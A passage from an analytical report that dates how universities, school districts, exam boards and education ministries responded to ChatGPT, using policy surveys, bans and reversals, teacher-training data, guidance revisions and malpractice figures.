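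British data provide a partial check. Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, ran automated searches on 16 February 2026 and found a public AI policy at 96 (59%) of the 163 British institutions that can award degrees. If the late monthly rate from 2023 had continued until then, 97% or 98% of universities would have had one.

Much of this apparent failure of the extrapolation probably comes from the search method. Illingworth could not see policies behind a university login, or text that a browser loads only after the page opens. For 39 of the 67 institutions without a result, the search found a link that did not lead to an AI policy, sometimes because the university had moved or removed the page. Even in the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, it found policies at only 75%. It is unlikely that a quarter of these universities had written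 nothing about AI more than three years after ChatGPT came out. The 2023 study also relied on public websites, so it probably missed some policies too, and the true lags may be somewhat shorter than its curve implies.

The type of institution also made a large difference. Illingworth found public policies at 69% of the universities founded since 1992 but at only 18% of specialist institutions, such as conservatoires and arts universities. Hardly any of these specialist institutions appear in a list of the world's top 500.

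Surveys can pick up rules that outsiders can't see, but their results depend on who answers and what that person thinks a policy is. UNESCO's figure of under 10% for schools and universities in May 2023 also appears in UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms*. Media & Learning's figure of 19% for universities comes from a 2025 UNESCO survey. For the United States, Jenay Robert of EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, has presented results from two yearly surveys of staff. Tyton Partners also polls American colleges every year, most recently for *Time for Class 2026*. Its research partner, the software company D2L, compares the latest result with 2023 in *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It*.

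| When | Whom the figure covers | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | US colleges | A formal AI policy | 3% | D2L |
| 2 May 2023 | Top 500 universities worldwide | A policy on the public website | 26% | *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* |
| May 2023 | Schools and universities in UNESCO's networks | Any policy or guidance, even oral | Under 10% | UN Geneva |
| 2024 edition | 830 respondents to EDUCAUSE | Any AI-related acceptable use policy | 23% | Robert |
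| November 2024 | 783 respondents to EDUCAUSE | Any AI-related acceptable use policy | 39% | Robert |
| 2025 | Universities with formal links to UNESCO | A formal AI policy | 19% | Media & Learning |
| February 2026 | 163 British institutions | A policy that an automated search could find | 59% | Illingworth |
| April–May 2026 | US colleges | An institution-wide AI policy | 32% | Tyton Partners |

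These figures come from surveys of different people on different topics, so they can't be read as a trend. The drops from 26% to under 10% within a month, and from 39% in late 2024 to 19% the following year, do not mean that universities were abolishing their policies.

The spring 2023 figures differ mainly because the samples differed. UNESCO used a looser definition than the website study and still got a lower figure, partly because it included schools. But even among its universities, only 13% had any guidance. That matches the share for universities ranked 401 to 500, and unranked institutions probably did no better. The 26% is therefore a better estimate for famous universities than for universities in general.

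The 19% from 2025 needs more care because Media & Learning, summarising an OECD paper, presents it as a share of institutions worldwide. UNESCO sent the questionnaire to academics who hold UNESCO Chairs, which formally link them to the agency, and to the coordinators of its university networks. Each answered for a whole university, though a professor may not know what the central administration has approved. EdCentral's *UNESCO survey* describes what is almost certainly the same survey and reports that nearly two-thirds of the institutions had guidance or were developing it. Depending on which figure they quoted, a journalist could use the survey to show that universities had largely responded or had barely begun.

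EDUCAUSE asked whether the respondent's institution had any AI-related acceptable use policy. Such a policy governs the use of an institution's technology, and might cover confidential data but not essays. The respondents were individual staff members, so a large university could appear many times. In the later survey, nearly a fifth of them did not know whether their institution had a policy. Among those who did know, the share with a policy rose from 30% to 48% between the two surveys, which puts the halfway point at slightly more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Size mattered, as rank did in the website study, and the figure was 52% at the largest institutions and 40% at the smallest.

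Small samples from other regions do not change the picture much. IREX, an American non-profit that works on education abroad, surveyed 76 people in 25 countries, most of whom were in Africa and the Middle East, for its *Higher Education AI Readiness Report* (2026). It found that 39.5% of respondents reported approved AI-related policies, but the sample is so small that this figure is little more than anecdotal.

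Tyton Partners uses the strictest definition of a policy and has the longest run of data. Its 2026 survey covered more than 3,000 students, instructors and administrators at over 750 American institutions, and only 32% of the administrators reported an institution-wide policy. EDUCAUSE reported a higher figure a year and a half earlier, most likely because it counted "any AI-related acceptable use policy," which is a much easier standard to meet.

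From the increase from 3% to 32% over three years, we can estimate that about 1% of the colleges still without a formal policy adopted one each month, compared with nearly 10% for the top 500 universities in March and April 2023. At that slower rate, half of American colleges would have a formal policy only around the end of 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release. This extrapolation is even less reliable than the one for the top 500, because it uses only two data points. It may also be too pessimistic. D2L reports that another 55% of institutions were working on a policy in 2026 and that 9% did not expect to develop one. If a third of the colleges working on a policy finished it, half of all colleges would have one.

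## Tracing bans, reversals and training in school systems

School districts ran the laptops and networks that many of their students used, so they could block ChatGPT without writing a policy first. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022, within about a month of its release. New York City had done the same by 3 January 2023, the day Aarhus became the first of the top 500 universities to issue a policy. Guidance and training took much longer. New York City took more than three years to issue guidance on AI, and the share of American teachers who had attended at least one training session on it did not reach half until autumn 2025.

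### New York City's first ban

New York City has the largest school system in the United States, with about 900,000 students. On 3 January 2023, 34 days after ChatGPT's release, officials confirmed that they had blocked it on the education department's devices and networks for both teachers and students. A spokesperson quoted in Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* said the department was worried about harm to learning and about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers. The block may have started some days earlier, so the delay could be slightly shorter.

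The block was weaker than the word "ban" suggests. Schools could ask for access, and David Banks, then the chancellor in charge of the system, later pointed out that YouTube, Netflix and Roblox were on the same restricted list. The block also had no effect on phones, home computers or any network the department did not run, and students did much of their unsupervised writing at home. It could stop a student from generating an answer on a school laptop during a lesson, when a teacher was already in the room.

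Banks reversed course on 18 May 2023, 169 days after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT Caught NYC Schools Off Guard*, an article for Chalkbeat, Banks (2023) wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. His staff had talked to technology companies and to teachers already using the tools. At one middle school in Queens, students were asking ChatGPT questions and checking its answers, while their teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading. Banks still thought the initial caution had been justified. He gave no figures on cheating or on how many students used ChatGPT, so the reversal is not evidence that the original problem had shrunk.

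Day 169 is the date of an announcement, and it is less certain when the filter changed. Banks did not write that ChatGPT had been removed from the restricted list. Klein asked the department whether it would keep some restrictions, but had received no answer when *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* (Klein, 2023) was published. By October, *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) described the block as reversed in May.

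### New York City's long wait for guidance

The city then announced an AI Policy Lab on 4 October 2023, which would work with about 15 other districts on questions such as privacy, lesson planning and whether students should use ChatGPT for assignments. Few districts had answers at the time. Keith Krueger, who runs an association of school technology officials, told Klein that few people in a group of Californian superintendents and technology staff raised their hands when Krueger asked whether they had AI policies. Nearly all did when asked whether they were considering one.

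| Date | Days since ChatGPT's release | What New York City did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2023 | 34 | Confirmed the block |
| 18 May 2023 | 169 | Announced the reversal |
| 4 October 2023 | 308 | Announced the policy lab |
| 24 March 2026 | 1,210 | Released its first guidance |
| 2 September 2026 | 1,372 | Announced a one-year moratorium for younger students |

New York City Public Schools (2026) called the March document a "first iteration" and said staff had developed it over the previous year, so drafting began roughly two years after the reversal. The guidance used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk. For example, staff could use AI to brainstorm or format documents, but not to grade work, counsel students or monitor their behaviour.

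The March draft satisfied few of the parents who cared most. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that it put almost all student use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents demanded a moratorium instead, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" and delayed it. If the March text was only a draft, the city's first real guidance came in September, five months later.

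The September policy is much stricter. It bars generative AI for nearly 600,000 students, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (about age 14). According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), up to 50,000 high-school students may try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision. One of them, the reading and writing program Quill, is limited to 15 minutes a week. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says a panel of parents, students, teachers and others will issue recommendations in April 2027 for later years.

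None of New York City's rules on students' use has yet lasted a year. The block lasted about four and a half months and the March guidance less than six, and the moratorium will not have been in place for a year until September 2027. The city's delay in adopting a first lasting rule therefore still can't be measured four years after ChatGPT came out, which makes the city a censored observation.

### Los Angeles and other American districts

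Los Angeles, the second-largest district, blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 to protect academic honesty while it assessed the risks and benefits, a spokesperson said in Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*. No announcement marks the end of this block as clearly as Banks's article does in New York. In late August 2023, the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, was still describing students on district devices as restricted, according to PYMNTS's *Educators Rethink ChatGPT's Place in the Classroom*, so the block lasted nearly eight months at least.

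Los Angeles later let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons on digital citizenship, according to the trade news site K-12 Dive. Then on 2 September 2026, hours after New York's announcement, the district said it had blocked generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. This was the second time it had blocked the technology with plans to set its policy later. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the news surprised school board members and parents at the first meeting of a committee the board had created to recommend an AI policy.

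In other districts, blocking ChatGPT did not always involve a policy change. Baltimore County told Chalkbeat in January 2023 that it had blocked ChatGPT but had not created or changed any policy because of it. Chicago, Philadelphia and Jefferson County, Kentucky, had not blocked the site, and Jefferson County said nobody had raised concerns. Opinion has since shifted in Chicago, where school board candidates have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

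### The Australian states

Australia's states run its public schools, and several blocked ChatGPT around the start of the school year in late January 2023. New South Wales acted first, and Queensland and Tasmania had joined it by 27 January, 58 days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Australian states block ChatGPT in schools* (Pearlman, 2023). Victoria and Western Australia also blocked it. South Australia instead allowed AI except in graded work, as the Western Australian teachers' union SSTUWA told its members.

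Victoria's block is the most instructive because its stated reason was an age limit, which had little to do with essays. The Canberra Times' *Chatbot program banned in Victorian state schools* reported that the education department cited OpenAI's terms, which required users to be 18 or older. Later in 2023 OpenAI lowered the age to 13, and the department lifted the block for secondary students aged 13 or older, as Princes Hill Secondary College's *Policy snippets* explained to parents. It kept the block for primary schools. The ban therefore ended for most secondary students because a company changed its terms, whether or not their teachers had found a way to deal with AI-written homework.

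Elsewhere, restrictions lasted longer or were replaced by a department's own chatbot. The ACT Education Directorate (2023), which runs public schools in and around Canberra, was still restricting AI on students' laptops on 5 December 2023, though its staff could use it. The NSW Department of Education built NSWEduChat, a chatbot with filtered content and stronger privacy protections. It tried the chatbot in 16 schools at the start of 2024 and in 50 by the second term, then gave it to all staff later that year and eventually to all students from Year 5 to Year 12. This took longer than a block would have, but it gave students a tool they could use.

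Australia's education ministers agreed in February 2023 that generative AI was a national priority. In October, ten to eleven months after ChatGPT's release, they published the Australian Government Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023). It has six principles and 25 more specific statements. Under one of these, schools should tell students in each assessment how they may use AI, and design the work so that it still fairly reflects a student's ability. The ministers called the framework "aspirational", and it contains no penalties, so it counts as a first rule but not a binding one.

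Australia's education ministers promised to review their framework for generative AI in schools within 12 months and every year after that, because the technology was moving fast. They endorsed the first review in June 2025, about 20 months after the framework was published. The Australian Government Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* reported that the framework had correctly anticipated problems such as deepfakes. That may be true, but broad principles go out of date much more slowly than rules that name particular tools or tasks.

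### How long training and guidance took in American schools

Training teachers is slower than blocking ChatGPT because it has to reach millions of people, while a block needs only a few technicians. RAND, an American research organisation, has surveyed schools and districts about training since 2023. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) found that district leaders were more interested in getting teachers to use AI than in writing rules for students, mainly because they thought it could make teachers' jobs easier. *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, by CSBA, California's school boards association, gives the sample sizes for that survey, and eSchool News' *More districts eye AI training for teachers* (2025) compares it with the next one. Kaufman, Woo and colleagues surveyed school principals for *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence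 Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, and eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) covers RAND's 2025 results. Education Week (2025) asked teachers directly whether they had received any training.

| When | Who answered | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 231 districts | 23% had trained teachers on AI | eSchool News |
| Autumn 2023 | The same 231 districts | 5% had a policy on students' use; 31% were writing one | CSBA |
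| 2023 | Teachers | 13% had had any AI training | Education Week |
| Spring 2024 | 3,631 principals | 18% said their school or district had given guidance | Kaufman and colleagues |
| Autumn 2024 | A new national sample of districts | 48% had trained teachers on AI | eSchool News |
| October 2024 | Teachers | 42% had had any AI training | Education Week |
| 2025 | Principals | 45% had a policy | eSchool News |
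| Autumn 2025 | 693 educators | 50% of the teachers had had any AI training | Education Week |
| February–March 2026 | 2,069 teachers | 82% had no formal guidance on using AI in their own work | Gallup |

Districts did less than they had planned. In autumn 2023, 60% said they had already trained teachers or would do so by the end of that school year, but the following autumn only 48% of a new sample had done so. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the 60% came from a sample of 231 and has a margin of error of about six points, but it probably does not explain all of it. Forecasts based on officials' stated plans should therefore allow for some of them to fall behind schedule.

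Poorer districts were well behind in training teachers. K-12 Dive reports that 67% of low-poverty districts had provided training by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. Langreo reported that RAND, projecting from districts' own plans, expected nearly all low-poverty districts but only six in ten high-poverty ones to have done so by autumn 2025. Even if every district kept to its plans, the share of high-poverty districts that had trained teachers would still be lower than the share of low-poverty districts a year earlier. Guidance was similarly uneven in the 2023–24 school year, when 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported having some, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools.

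"Trained" is also a low standard. Education Week counted teachers as trained after a single session, and a district could report that it had trained its teachers without reaching all of them. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago estimates that 64% of schools had offered any AI training by 2025.

Written rules spread a little faster after a slow start. If RAND's two figures for principals are comparable, about 3% of the schools without guidance gained it each month between 2024 and 2025, and half of all schools would have had it by late 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the 2024 survey did not define AI and counted any guidance for staff or students. The rate among the top 500 universities in spring 2023 was about three times as high. Meanwhile, 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI to plan or teach lessons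 in spring 2025, more than 25 percentage points higher than in a RAND survey a year earlier, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

The principals' 45% is hard to reconcile with Gallup's 82% a few months later. The discrepancy is partly because Gallup asked about teachers' own work, and a school can have a policy on student cheating that doesn't cover lesson planning. Some policies have probably also never reached the staff. Forecasters should ask the people who are supposed to follow a rule, because the people who issued it will date the response too early.

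Some states now require school districts to adopt a policy on AI. Tennessee passed its law in 2024, and Ohio gave districts until 1 July 2026, 43 months after ChatGPT's release. These laws should raise the share of districts with a policy, but a district can comply by adopting a model policy that few of its teachers ever read.

### What the fast bans achieved

The best argument for the bans is that they gave officials time to learn about ChatGPT. Los Angeles and Victoria both presented theirs as temporary while officials studied the technology, and New York spent the four and a half months of its ban consulting people who knew more about it. A school system that does not know whether a product is safe for children has good reason to keep it off its laptops for a term. Victoria also had a duty to take the age limit seriously, and its block dealt with that problem completely.

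But school systems produced little in that time. When New York's ban ended, teachers had been promised a toolkit and examples but had no rules. Australia did better, with a national framework by October 2023, but the blocks probably did not help. South Australia, which had not banned AI outright, sat on the same national taskforce as the other states and got the same framework on the same day.

Critics of the bans argued that they would only move students' use of ChatGPT to home devices. Carvalho came close to conceding this in August 2023, when he said that children with unfiltered internet at home were already benefiting from the tools, while those who relied on the district's devices could not do so. The head of Western Australia's education department made a similar concession about teachers, saying, "We can't stop what people are doing outside of school." None of this shows that use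 moved. To find out, someone would have to compare, say, homework in New York and Los Angeles with homework in Chicago and Philadelphia during spring 2023. I suspect that little moved, because most of the cheating was already happening at home.

 The blocks probably left that cheating much as it was, and the students who lost most were those without a computer of their own.

New York's block also shut out teachers unless their school applied for access, just when they needed to find out what ChatGPT could do with their assignments. Canberra restricted only students, so its teachers could still test the tool.

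Blocking has become harder since January 2023, when a district could add one website to a filter. Generative AI is now built into search engines, translation tools and presentation software. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that it may be impossible to switch it off for a whole school. Los Angeles has resorted to telling students not to interact with the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls the difficulty a lazy reason not to try, and argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products.

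Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York officials are disabling AI features in 38 programs that schools already use, though they had not named the programs eight days before term began. They also admit that they have little hard data on how much students and teachers were using AI before the ban. Unless they collect some soon, the panel that reports in April 2027 will struggle to tell whether the second ban worked better than the first.

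## Following exam boards from first guidance to changed assessments

Exam boards, unlike school districts, set the work that students hand in for marks, so they can change it. England's boards had written guidance on ChatGPT within four months of its release. But almost four years after the release, A-level history students were still writing a largely unsupervised essay for a fifth of their marks.

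### Dating the first guidance

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), through which the boards agree common rules, published its first guidance on AI on 28 March 2023, 118 days after ChatGPT's release. The February 2024 revision of JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) puts first publication at 26 April 2023, which would make the delay 147 days, about a quarter longer. But one of the boards announced the document on 28 March, in OCR's *JCQ guidance* (2023), and Tes' *Coursework should be completed under 'direct supervision' amid AI fears* (2023) reported its contents that afternoon. Another board followed the next day with AQA's *Artificial intelligence use in assessments* (2023). A school's copy of the original version of JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) has no date on its cover, so JCQ may have taken the April date from a reissue.

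JCQ took 118 days, close to the median of 113 days for universities that issued rules in the first five months. But JCQ's document applied to about 6,000 schools and colleges in England, while each university's rules applied only to that university.

### How much of it was new

In *ChatGPT*, an article for the newspaper Schools Week, Booth reported that JCQ considered it malpractice, the boards' word for cheating and other breaches of the rules, for students to hand in AI-written work as their own. Those who did could be disqualified or barred from future exams. Students could use AI where an assessment allowed the internet, as long as they credited it, kept a screenshot of their questions and its answers, and briefly explained how they had used it.

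JCQ told teachers to look at drafts and, "where appropriate", to have students do enough of the work in class for teachers to be sure who had written it. It also suggested a short conversation with the student about the finished piece. Teachers were to watch for American spellings, overblown language and typed work from students who normally wrote by hand. JCQ also pointed them to detection software, including OpenAI's own classifier, which OpenAI withdrew less than four months later because it was not accurate enough.

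Most of JCQ's guidance restated existing rules. Teachers already had to refuse work that was not the student's own, and there were already penalties for plagiarism and for signing a false declaration of authorship. JCQ itself introduced the guidance as a reminder of good practice applied to AI. The main additions were instructions for crediting a chatbot, signs of AI use to look for, and a requirement that schools cover AI in their malpractice policies.

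Restating the old rules was still useful. In January 2023, a student could have argued that AI-generated text was not copied because nobody else had written it, and the guidance settled that argument. Because the penalties already existed, JCQ's first rule on AI was binding from the day it was issued, which was true of hardly any university's. The guidance did not change any coursework tasks, so the teachers who marked them had to catch AI-written essays.

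### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

JCQ first revised the guidance on 2 February 2024, ten months after publishing it. According to AQA's *Updated JCQ guidance* (2024), the changes followed a survey and added real cases of malpractice and advice on private candidates, who enter exams without being taught at the school where they sit them. Under a new section on marking work by students who acknowledged using AI, markers were to give no credit for anything the student had not done independently. A student who properly credited ChatGPT for a paragraph would therefore avoid a penalty but earn no marks for it.

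JCQ published the next version, *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), on 30 April 2025. JCQ now wrote that schools "must" explain the rules to students and keep their malpractice policies up to date on AI, where in 2024 it had written "should". Teachers were to sign off only work they were confident was the student's own, and schools needed a set procedure for suspicions that arose before a student had signed the declaration.

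In the same version, JCQ softened its list of ways to prevent misuse. The 2024 list, which included supervised class time and checks on drafts, gave actions that schools "should" take, but in 2025 JCQ introduced the list as things they "could" do. JCQ's separate instructions for coursework still covered supervision and authentication, so the change matters less than it might seem. Still, it is odd that JCQ made the paperwork compulsory while making the steps most likely to stop an AI-written essay sound optional. In a note on its revisions, JCQ said it had kept the updates "to a minimum" and defended coursework as a way to assess skills that exams cannot.

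### Ofqual's letter and the boards' replies

In March 2023, Jo Saxton, then chief regulator at Ofqual, the exams regulator, suggested that students do some of their coursework under supervision. JCQ made the same suggestion a few weeks later. On 2 March 2026, three years after Saxton's suggestion, her successor, Ian Bauckham, wrote to the boards asking for "immediate steps" to deter, detect and prevent AI misuse, including a more rigorous way for students and teachers to confirm who had written the work (Ofqual, 2026). He wanted each board's plans by the end of the month.

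He did not claim to have evidence of widespread cheating. He accepted that the number of detected cases was "relatively low", and said he was acting because teachers and school leaders were concerned about how much misuse there really was. So the regulator acted on a problem it could not measure, 1,188 days after ChatGPT's release, and the reasons to suspect that problem had hardly changed since the first month.

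A week later Ofqual sent school leaders its *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), which asked them to find out which of their courses included coursework, brief staff on JCQ's policy, and check that their own policies explicitly covered AI. JCQ had been asking schools to do the last of these since 2023. Ofqual presumably doubted that every school had done it, though it gave no figures.

Booth (2026) reported in April, in *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*, that the boards had sent their replies but refused to show them to journalists. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the boards had offered to change how they authenticated work or had described what they already did. Bauckham called some of their proposals interesting and was still evaluating them. JCQ said it would keep strengthening its guidance and developing ways to detect AI.

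In the same interview Bauckham said that getting rid of coursework based on extended writing could "never be off the table", and that in some cases it might be right. He also described milder options, in which teachers would review the work at more checkpoints and sign off each stage, or students would have to give fuller references and footnotes. Fuller footnotes would probably be the weaker safeguard, since chatbots can supply them too. He was less worried about art, where students often work with paint and pens in front of a teacher.

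The firmest statement came on 18 November 2026, when Bauckham told the boards in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three English A-levels. He wrote that it was getting harder to establish reliably that long pieces of unsupervised writing were entirely the student's own. In a Schools Week article, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), he also described what he was hearing from teachers, who now had to check essays for an unfamiliar style, a sudden jump in quality or unexpected length, and then decide when a suspicion was strong enough to report.

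Ofqual had not yet published the proposals or opened a formal consultation. A-levels take two years, so even if new rules were ready for students starting in September 2027, the first grades under them would come in summer 2029, more than six and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Ofqual could shorten that delay only by changing the rules for students partway through their course.

### Writing AI into the new V Levels

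Designing a new qualification around AI is easier than changing an old one. England is introducing V Levels, vocational courses the size of an A-level, with the first three subjects due in September 2027. *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Bauckham promised "far, far more scrutiny" of any plans for written coursework in new and reformed qualifications. He pointed to the law school at University College London, which had decided to rely more on in-person assessment.

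Ofqual's *Regulating post-16 VTQs at L2 and L3*, a consultation that closed on 2 July, suggested two ways to protect marks from the use of AI. Boards could choose tasks that AI was less able to do for a student, such as a performance, a practical demonstration or a physical product. Or they could keep a written task and control how students did it, with close supervision, limits on internet access and secure storage between sessions.

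The final rules followed on 10 September. Ofqual's *V Level qualification-level assessment guidance* (2026) told boards to consider how likely cheating was in each kind of task. It singled out tasks that test only knowledge and understanding, and tasks that a board reuses every year. Where boards find a weakness, Ofqual's existing general conditions require them to consider what reasonable steps to take. Like JCQ in 2023, Ofqual was mostly applying an existing duty to AI. But Ofqual addressed the people designing the assessments, before they had finished, while JCQ had mainly addressed teachers.

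Ofqual confirmed that timetabled assessments are worth 40% of the marks in V Levels and other forms 60%, so it did not respond to AI by making them mostly exams. The 60% share is three times that of coursework in A-level history. AQA supported the split but noted that a student who did badly in the timetabled part might still pass on the 60% alone, which could damage confidence in the qualification.

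The 60% is less exposed to AI use than it looks, because Ofqual defines non-exam assessment broadly. Ofqual counts an assessment as an exam only if the board marks it and sets the time when every student takes it. A supervised computer test that each college schedules for itself therefore counts as non-exam assessment. The amount of unsupervised writing in V Levels will depend on what the boards now design and Ofqual approves.

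Ofqual has also proposed changes to GCSEs, which most pupils in England take at 16. Its *Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes assessing most of the subjects being reformed for 2029 entirely by exam. The proposal does not belong in a dataset of responses to ChatGPT, because an earlier government had already removed most coursework from GCSEs in the 2010s, and subjects such as mathematics and English literature would stay as they are.

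The table sets each step against the five stages of response.

| Date | Days since release | Step | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | 118 | JCQ's first guidance | First rule, and binding through existing penalties |
| 2 February 2024 | 429 | First revision | No new stage; clearer rules on marking |
| 30 April 2025 | 882 | Second revision | No new stage; firmer binding duties for schools |
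| 2 March 2026 | 1,188 | Ofqual's letter to the boards | No new stage; a demand for plans |
| 17 April 2026 | 1,234 | Report of Bauckham's remark on scrapping coursework | No new stage |
| 10 September 2026 | 1,380 | V Level rules | Binding rule for boards, on courses that start in 2027 |
| 18 November 2026 | 1,449 | Promise of proposals for history and English | No new stage; a decision to propose changes |

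No step in the table is a practice change. Bauckham's account suggests that teachers now check coursework more suspiciously, which is a practice change of a kind, but it relies on what teachers told him during school visits and has no clear starting date. The coursework task itself has not changed in A-level history or English after four years, so both subjects are still censored observations. Effective control is further away, because no published test shows whether any of the guidance made an AI-written essay less likely to pass undetected.

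### What the malpractice figures can show

Exam boards penalised students for AI plagiarism in 100 cases in the summer 2025 GCSEs and A-levels, up from 85 the year before, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). The 2025 cases made up 2% of all student malpractice, while phones and other communication devices accounted for 2,225 cases. Nearly 1.4 million students got results, so there were about seven AI cases per 100,000 students.

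The figure covers only cases that ended in a penalty, so it excludes suspected cheating that nobody could prove. It also excludes cheating that teachers caught early and the school handled itself. Under JCQ's rules, a school that finds AI misuse before the student signs the declaration of authorship can deal with it without telling the board.

Proven cases also exclude misuse that nobody noticed. If teachers and boards missed 94% of AI-written work, as the markers did in the Reading blind test, 100 proven cases would imply about 1,700 real ones. The true number could easily be lower, because school teachers know their students' writing much better than university markers reading anonymous scripts do. But it could just as easily be higher, because the Reading answers were entirely AI-written, and a student who rewrites a chatbot's draft is harder to catch.

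Vocational qualifications better show what happens where coursework is common. Camden (2026), in *Cheating now worst in functional skills exams*, reported Ofqual's figures for the vocational courses that count in school and college performance tables. Plagiarism rose from 4.8% of student malpractice cases in 2022–23 to 34.3% in 2024–25, when 320 of the 420 plagiarism cases involved AI. That is more than three times the number in GCSEs and A-levels, from about 720,000 certificates.

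Better detection may explain some of the rise, as Ofqual warned, and certificates are not the same as students. But total malpractice cases in these courses fell over the same period, so plagiarism did not rise just because colleges were reporting more malpractice of every kind. The A-level count is probably low largely because A-levels contain little coursework. Ofqual published these vocational figures in May 2026, its first since 2021, so for almost three and a half years after ChatGPT's release there was no official count for the courses where the problem was most visible.

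### The International Baccalaureate and Scotland

At the end of February 2023, the International Baccalaureate (IB), whose diploma students take in schools around the world, announced that it would not ban ChatGPT. Students could use text from it if they credited it like any other source, but presenting that text as their own would break the IB's existing rules on academic integrity. JCQ took nearly the same position about a month later, in March.

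The IB had more at stake than England's boards, which could assume that only a few of their subjects were exposed. Every IB diploma student writes an extended essay of up to 4,000 words, mostly outside class. The IB kept this essay, its main unsupervised task, and was no quicker to change it than England's boards were to change theirs.

The Scottish Qualifications Authority, then Scotland's exam authority, also relied on the rule that coursework had to be the student's own, but some of its coursework was already harder to fake. For Higher History, a qualification used for university entry, students research a question over several weeks, then write the essay in one supervised sitting of an hour and a half with a short sheet of notes. A determined student could use ChatGPT for the research and memorise a paragraph or two, but still had to write the essay in the room. The Higher English writing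 portfolio was less protected because students drafted it over a longer period.

Scotland did not design the history assignment in response to AI, so there is no response lag to record. The assignment is still useful for comparing the two countries, because a table of first rules would miss the difference. It also shows that Ofqual has a choice between keeping the A-level essay as it is and scrapping it.

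### Whether slow change was proportionate

The boards have a reasonable defence. Students earn most of their GCSE and A-level marks in supervised exams, which ChatGPT barely affected. In A-level history and English, coursework is worth 20%. If AI raised a student's coursework mark by 20 percentage points, the overall mark would rise by 4 points, less than half the usual distance between two grades. That is unfair to honest students near a grade boundary, but it does not make an A-level meaningless. A rushed change would also have had drawbacks. Students choose a course partly on how it is assessed, and many teachers think a long independent essay is the part of the course that best prepares students for university.

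The argument is weaker for vocational courses, where coursework can make up much more of the grade. It also leaves out what the student learned. Bauckham wrote in his March letter that coursework is supposed to teach something, and that a student who has a chatbot write it learns little even if the effect on the grade is small. The boards cannot use the low number of detected cases to show that misuse was rare. Ofqual evidently agreed, since it decided to act while the official number was still around 100.

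England's exam system could change quickly when ministers thought they had no alternative, as in 2020, when they cancelled a whole summer's exams at short notice. A few AI-written essays a year seemed much less urgent than a pandemic, and keeping the coursework through 2023 and 2024 was probably defensible given what the boards knew.

The boards also did little to find out whether teachers could recognise AI-written work, and that is harder to defend. In the summer of 2023, a board could have repeated the Reading test with experienced teachers marking 50 AI-written history essays. This would have cost little and required no change to any qualification, though a fair test would have had to give the teachers earlier work by the same students. The boards would have had good evidence for keeping coursework if teachers had caught most of the essays. If teachers had missed most of them, Ofqual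 could have started on its proposals for history and English about three years earlier.

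## Dating the guidance of ministries and international bodies

Education ministries began to issue advice on generative AI about four months after ChatGPT's release, but took much longer to issue binding rules. England's education department published a statement 119 days after the release, and Japan's published provisional guidelines after 216 days. By around the end of 2023, half of the 18 education systems in an OECD comparison had published guidance, but none of the 18 had passed a regulation.

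### The OECD's comparison of 18 education systems

Vidal, Vincent-Lancrin and Yun of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, based their comparison on governments' own answers about whether they had regulated generative AI in education, published or drafted guidance on it, or left the matter to schools. The answers cover 16 countries, plus England and the Flemish Community of Belgium, which run their own education systems.

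None of the 18 systems had a specific regulation in force in early 2024. France and Korea had each proposed one that was awaiting approval, and Korea's was part of a wider law to promote AI education. Nine systems had published non-binding guidance. Seven were drafting new or updated guidance, including four of those nine. The other six had published no guidance and were not drafting any.

Vidal and colleagues date some of their data to 13 December 2023, which was day 378. Exactly half of the systems had published guidance by about then, so the median lag for ministries was roughly a year or slightly more, compared with an estimated nine months for the top 500 universities. The true median for rich countries could well be longer, because fewer than half of the OECD's members are in the comparison and a ministry with guidance to show had more reason to answer. Governments also decided for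 themselves what counted as guidance.

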